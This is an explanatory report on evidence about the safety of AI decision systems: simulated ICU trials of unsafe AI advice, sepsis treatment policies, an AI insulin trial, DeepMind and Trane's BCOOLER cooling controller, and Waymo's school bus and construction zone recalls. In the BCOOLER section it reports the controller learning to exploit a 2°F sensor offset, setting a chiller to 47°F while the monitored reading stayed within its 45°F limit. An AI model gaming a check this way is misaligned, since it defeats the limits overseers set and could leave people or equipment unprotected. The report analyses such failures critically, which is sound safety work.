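A doctor usually makes the final decision, so the harm from a bad recommendation depends on whether the doctor follows it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two.

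The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried to persuade the doctor to change their mind, and two junior doctors then agreed to let the unsafe treatment go ahead.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, which is close to the retrained AI Clinician's rate of hazardous choices. If doctors reacted as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations, but also about 284 of the 980 safe ones, and patients would lose any benefit from those.

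Real mistakes may be harder to spot, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme. According to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants also had no time pressure and knew the system had never been tested on patients during their treatment.

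Sivaraman and colleagues used advice from a real system and chose difficult cases. They asked 228 intensive care doctors to choose treatments based on written descriptions of patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the doctors chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Following every recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of cases.

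The doctors often improved on poor advice by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressor. But they also chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

Warnings did not help more than recommendations. Doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues found that these doctors sometimes rejected good treatments because the system had wrongly listed them as dangerous. A list based on expert rules might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

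### From records to clinical trials

Testing a policy on records from many hospitals gives stronger evidence than using one database. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients in California to train a policy that decides when to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor. They then tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%.

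Patients whose treatment matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this means a death rate of about 35%. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients and checked for signs of confounding. In one check, they applied their method to an outcome that treatment should not affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. A strong link to this outcome would have suggested a flaw in the method. Such checks can reveal some bias but cannot rule out every unrecorded difference between patients.

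The same limitation applies to the AI Clinician. Its developers announced in Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that, based on past records, its decisions matched or improved on doctors' decisions 98% of the time. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (2026), a review, points out that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the system's suggestions does not show that following those suggestions helps, and recommends testing them in randomised trials.

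A few trials have tested treatment software. Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* summarises one in which Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to receive insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior doctors for five days. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI system was no more than 6 percentage points worse. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar.

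Doctors reviewed the system's recommendations every day, so the trial shows that the system and its supervisors worked well together, but not whether the system would be safe alone. It is unclear from the summary whether the system used reinforcement learning. The trial compared the system with doctors rather than with a version trained without expert knowledge, so it cannot show how much that knowledge contributes to safety.

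Researchers planned to test the AI Clinician first without showing its advice to the doctors treating the patients. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, a bedside study in four British intensive care units with about 64 participants, including both patients and doctors. The study would test whether the system can run in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. A copy of the study's registry entry, last updated in February 2023, gives June 2023 as the planned end date and lists the study's status as unknown.

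## Evidence from systems in commercial use

Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control cooling in occupied buildings, where a bad decision can waste energy, strain equipment or leave people too hot. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems. The experiments took place at a university where a single plant cools several buildings, and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Most earlier research on such controllers used only simulations, and the few real tests covered small systems such as one room or one floor of an office.

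### How the cooling controller chose its settings

Both sites cool their air with chilled water, which returns to the plant warm. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, remove the heat from the water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. If the towers use more power, the chillers need less, and the best balance depends on the weather and how much cooling the building needs. Trane's ordinary controller follows fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and physics.

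Every five minutes, the new controller, BCOOLER, reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. It then chooses up to 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward is the negative of the plant's energy use.

No single network outputs the action. Ten networks predict the results of possible actions, and a program uses their predictions to choose:

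1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey the engineers' limits on actions.
2. For each combination, predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of every sensor reading that has a limit.
3. Discard the combinations whose predicted readings break a limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

The program leaves a wider safety margin where the ten networks disagree more. In step 3, it adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average before comparing the result with an upper limit. Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 45°F. An average prediction of 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F gives 44.8°F, which passes. An average of 44.3°F with a standard deviation of 0.9°F gives 45.2°F, so the program discards that combination even though its average is lower.

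In step 4, disagreement normally counts against a combination too. But 5% of the time, the program favours combinations with uncertain energy use so that the networks can learn about them. Even then, it chooses only from combinations that passed both sets of limits. This restriction matters because BCOOLER learned on the real plants, with people inside the buildings, and the engineers retrained its networks every day.

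The limits on actions work like a mask and always hold, but the limits on sensor readings work like a shield with a learned model, so they hold only if the model's predictions are good enough.

### Turning the managers' knowledge into limits

The engineers and building managers agreed on 59 limits for actions and 24 for sensor readings. Luo and colleagues preferred limits to penalties partly because they found it very hard to get penalty values from the managers. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable but had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some limits were also complicated. One temperature ceiling depended on six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

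The first list of limits was too strict. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. In other cases, the limits blocked BCOOLER from actions that it would have chosen and that Trane's own controller did take. The engineers regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and worked with Trane to relax the limits that caused these problems.

Chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. This knowledge was therefore built into hand-written rules that set how many chillers to run, while BCOOLER controlled the other settings.

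Experts also helped to test the networks. Early versions were useless for choosing between settings because their predictions hardly depended on the settings. Trane's fixed rules had seldom varied them, and the networks could predict well from the weather and the building's needs alone. Hospital records similarly contain little data on doses that doctors rarely gave, but Trane's engineers could collect the missing data by trying other settings.

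To detect the problem, the engineers collected a few dozen relationships that a good network should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the demand for cooling is about 200 tons (roughly 700 kilowatts), but less when it is 800 tons. To test this, the engineers took one recorded situation, changed only the number of chillers and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They came to decide whether to deploy a new network mainly by its average score on these tests. They also narrowed the 176 available measurements to 50 and eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller.

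### Energy savings and safety

Each experiment lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's controller running the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only within the same group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

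This is a good test of energy use because both controllers ran the same plant in similar weather. It may understate the gain at a typical site, since the engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand. But both experiments took place between warm and cool seasons, so savings over a full year could differ. At the site with a detailed breakdown, BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

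There is less evidence on safety. Luo and colleagues measured how often the plant stayed within each limit on sensor readings during one of the experiments. BCOOLER met the limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did, and some violations occurred because a limit was too tight for either controller to meet. This suggests that the savings did not come from ignoring the limits, but it does not show that BCOOLER was safer than Trane's controller. Luo and colleagues conclude that people in the buildings were equally comfortable because BCOOLER respected the managers' limits, but they report no separate data on complaints or equipment wear.

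A limit also applies only to a sensor's reading, which can be wrong. In some cases, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, where a 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F at the main sensor. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same adjustment could have made the water too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

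The building's own control system checked each of BCOOLER's actions and could change it. Control returned to Trane's controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, or if staff switched BCOOLER off. A person then had to switch BCOOLER back on. The results come from BCOOLER running with all these safeguards. Luo and colleagues never ran it without the experts' limits, so nobody knows how much the limits contributed.

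### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

A cooling plant can usually exceed a temperature limit for a few minutes without much harm, but a car that drives past a stopped school bus may hit a child. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some driverless taxis run by Waymo slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

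Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December 2025, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to the report, the software also had features that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on.

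Each of the two aims is sensible. The fault appeared when engineers changed another part of the system and so changed which aim took priority. A test of the stopping rule before August could not have revealed this, so engineers need to repeat such tests after every update, even one that does not change the rule.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software on all affected cars that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

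The recall report does not describe how Waymo changed the priority. Waymo's engineers may have rewritten a rule, retrained a network with a different penalty, or done both. The case shows that a known rule can fail in use, but it is unclear which way of applying expert knowledge failed or which one fixed the problem.

### Violations after the update

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, objected that five more violations had occurred after Waymo reported the update in a letter dated 5 November. Some of these violations may have involved cars still running the old software, because installation continued until 17 November.

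In early December, the district offered Waymo the use of its buses and car park for further tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo mentions collecting data with the district on various light patterns and conditions. Waymo did not say whether it would use the data to train a network, adjust a rule or only check the cars' performance.

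The district's head of transport said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the session. A short test can easily miss a rare fault. If a car fails in one out of 1,000 encounters, 100 test encounters have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure.

At least one later violation happened differently. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

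Prioritizing staying stopped does not help if a person wrongly tells the car that the signals are off. Abouelazm and colleagues used a program as the adviser in their driving simulations, but a human adviser can make mistakes. A system that asks for help therefore needs protection against wrong answers as well as a good rule for when to ask.

### The 2026 query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed.

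Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents may have happened mostly before the end of March, or some may not have led to citations. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

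### What the incident counts can show

The published counts cover different things:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall report | Citations linked to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations documented by late November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations documented by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
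| Atlanta public schools | Violations recorded | 6 |
| NHTSA's summary of the query | Citations from the Austin district | 8 |
| NHTSA's summary of the query | All incidents | Confidential |

The figure of 19 comes from a letter cited in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Most of the 24 violations Austin had documented by mid-January therefore happened before the update was complete or within a few days of its completion. NHTSA's majority presumably includes many incidents from later months, other cities or other kinds of report. Outsiders cannot check this because the total is confidential.

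Even a full count would need to be compared with how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the weekly average fell from 2.2 to 0.9. If the cars also met more buses each week after the update, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further. In this example, the update would have greatly reduced the rate of violations but not eliminated them.

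NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and to describe the role of remote assistants and every relevant change to the system. Complete answers would help to distinguish faults in recognising buses from faults in priorities or in human advice.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.7% of that, so its cars broke the rule less often than other drivers only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

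The cooling engineers could avoid such problems by alternating two controllers on the same plant. Waymo could hardly alternate its old and new software, because it would knowingly be sending faulty cars near children. It could instead test both versions on recorded encounters in a simulator, though the simulator may leave out whatever caused the later violations.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

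Waymo says the fault may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which a reasonable aim also overrode a more important one.

Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It is unclear from the public record whether Waymo changed recognition and priorities through training or written rules. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and made more remote help available to cars that enter one.

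Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May while its engineers worked on the software, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. Such a restriction acts as a very simple shield. It keeps a car out of a closed freeway lane even if the car cannot recognise a cone, but it also rules out many trips that would have been safe.

The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction in November 2025. It wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. This would have prevented most encounters with school buses whether or not the update worked, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day. According to the district, Waymo disagreed.
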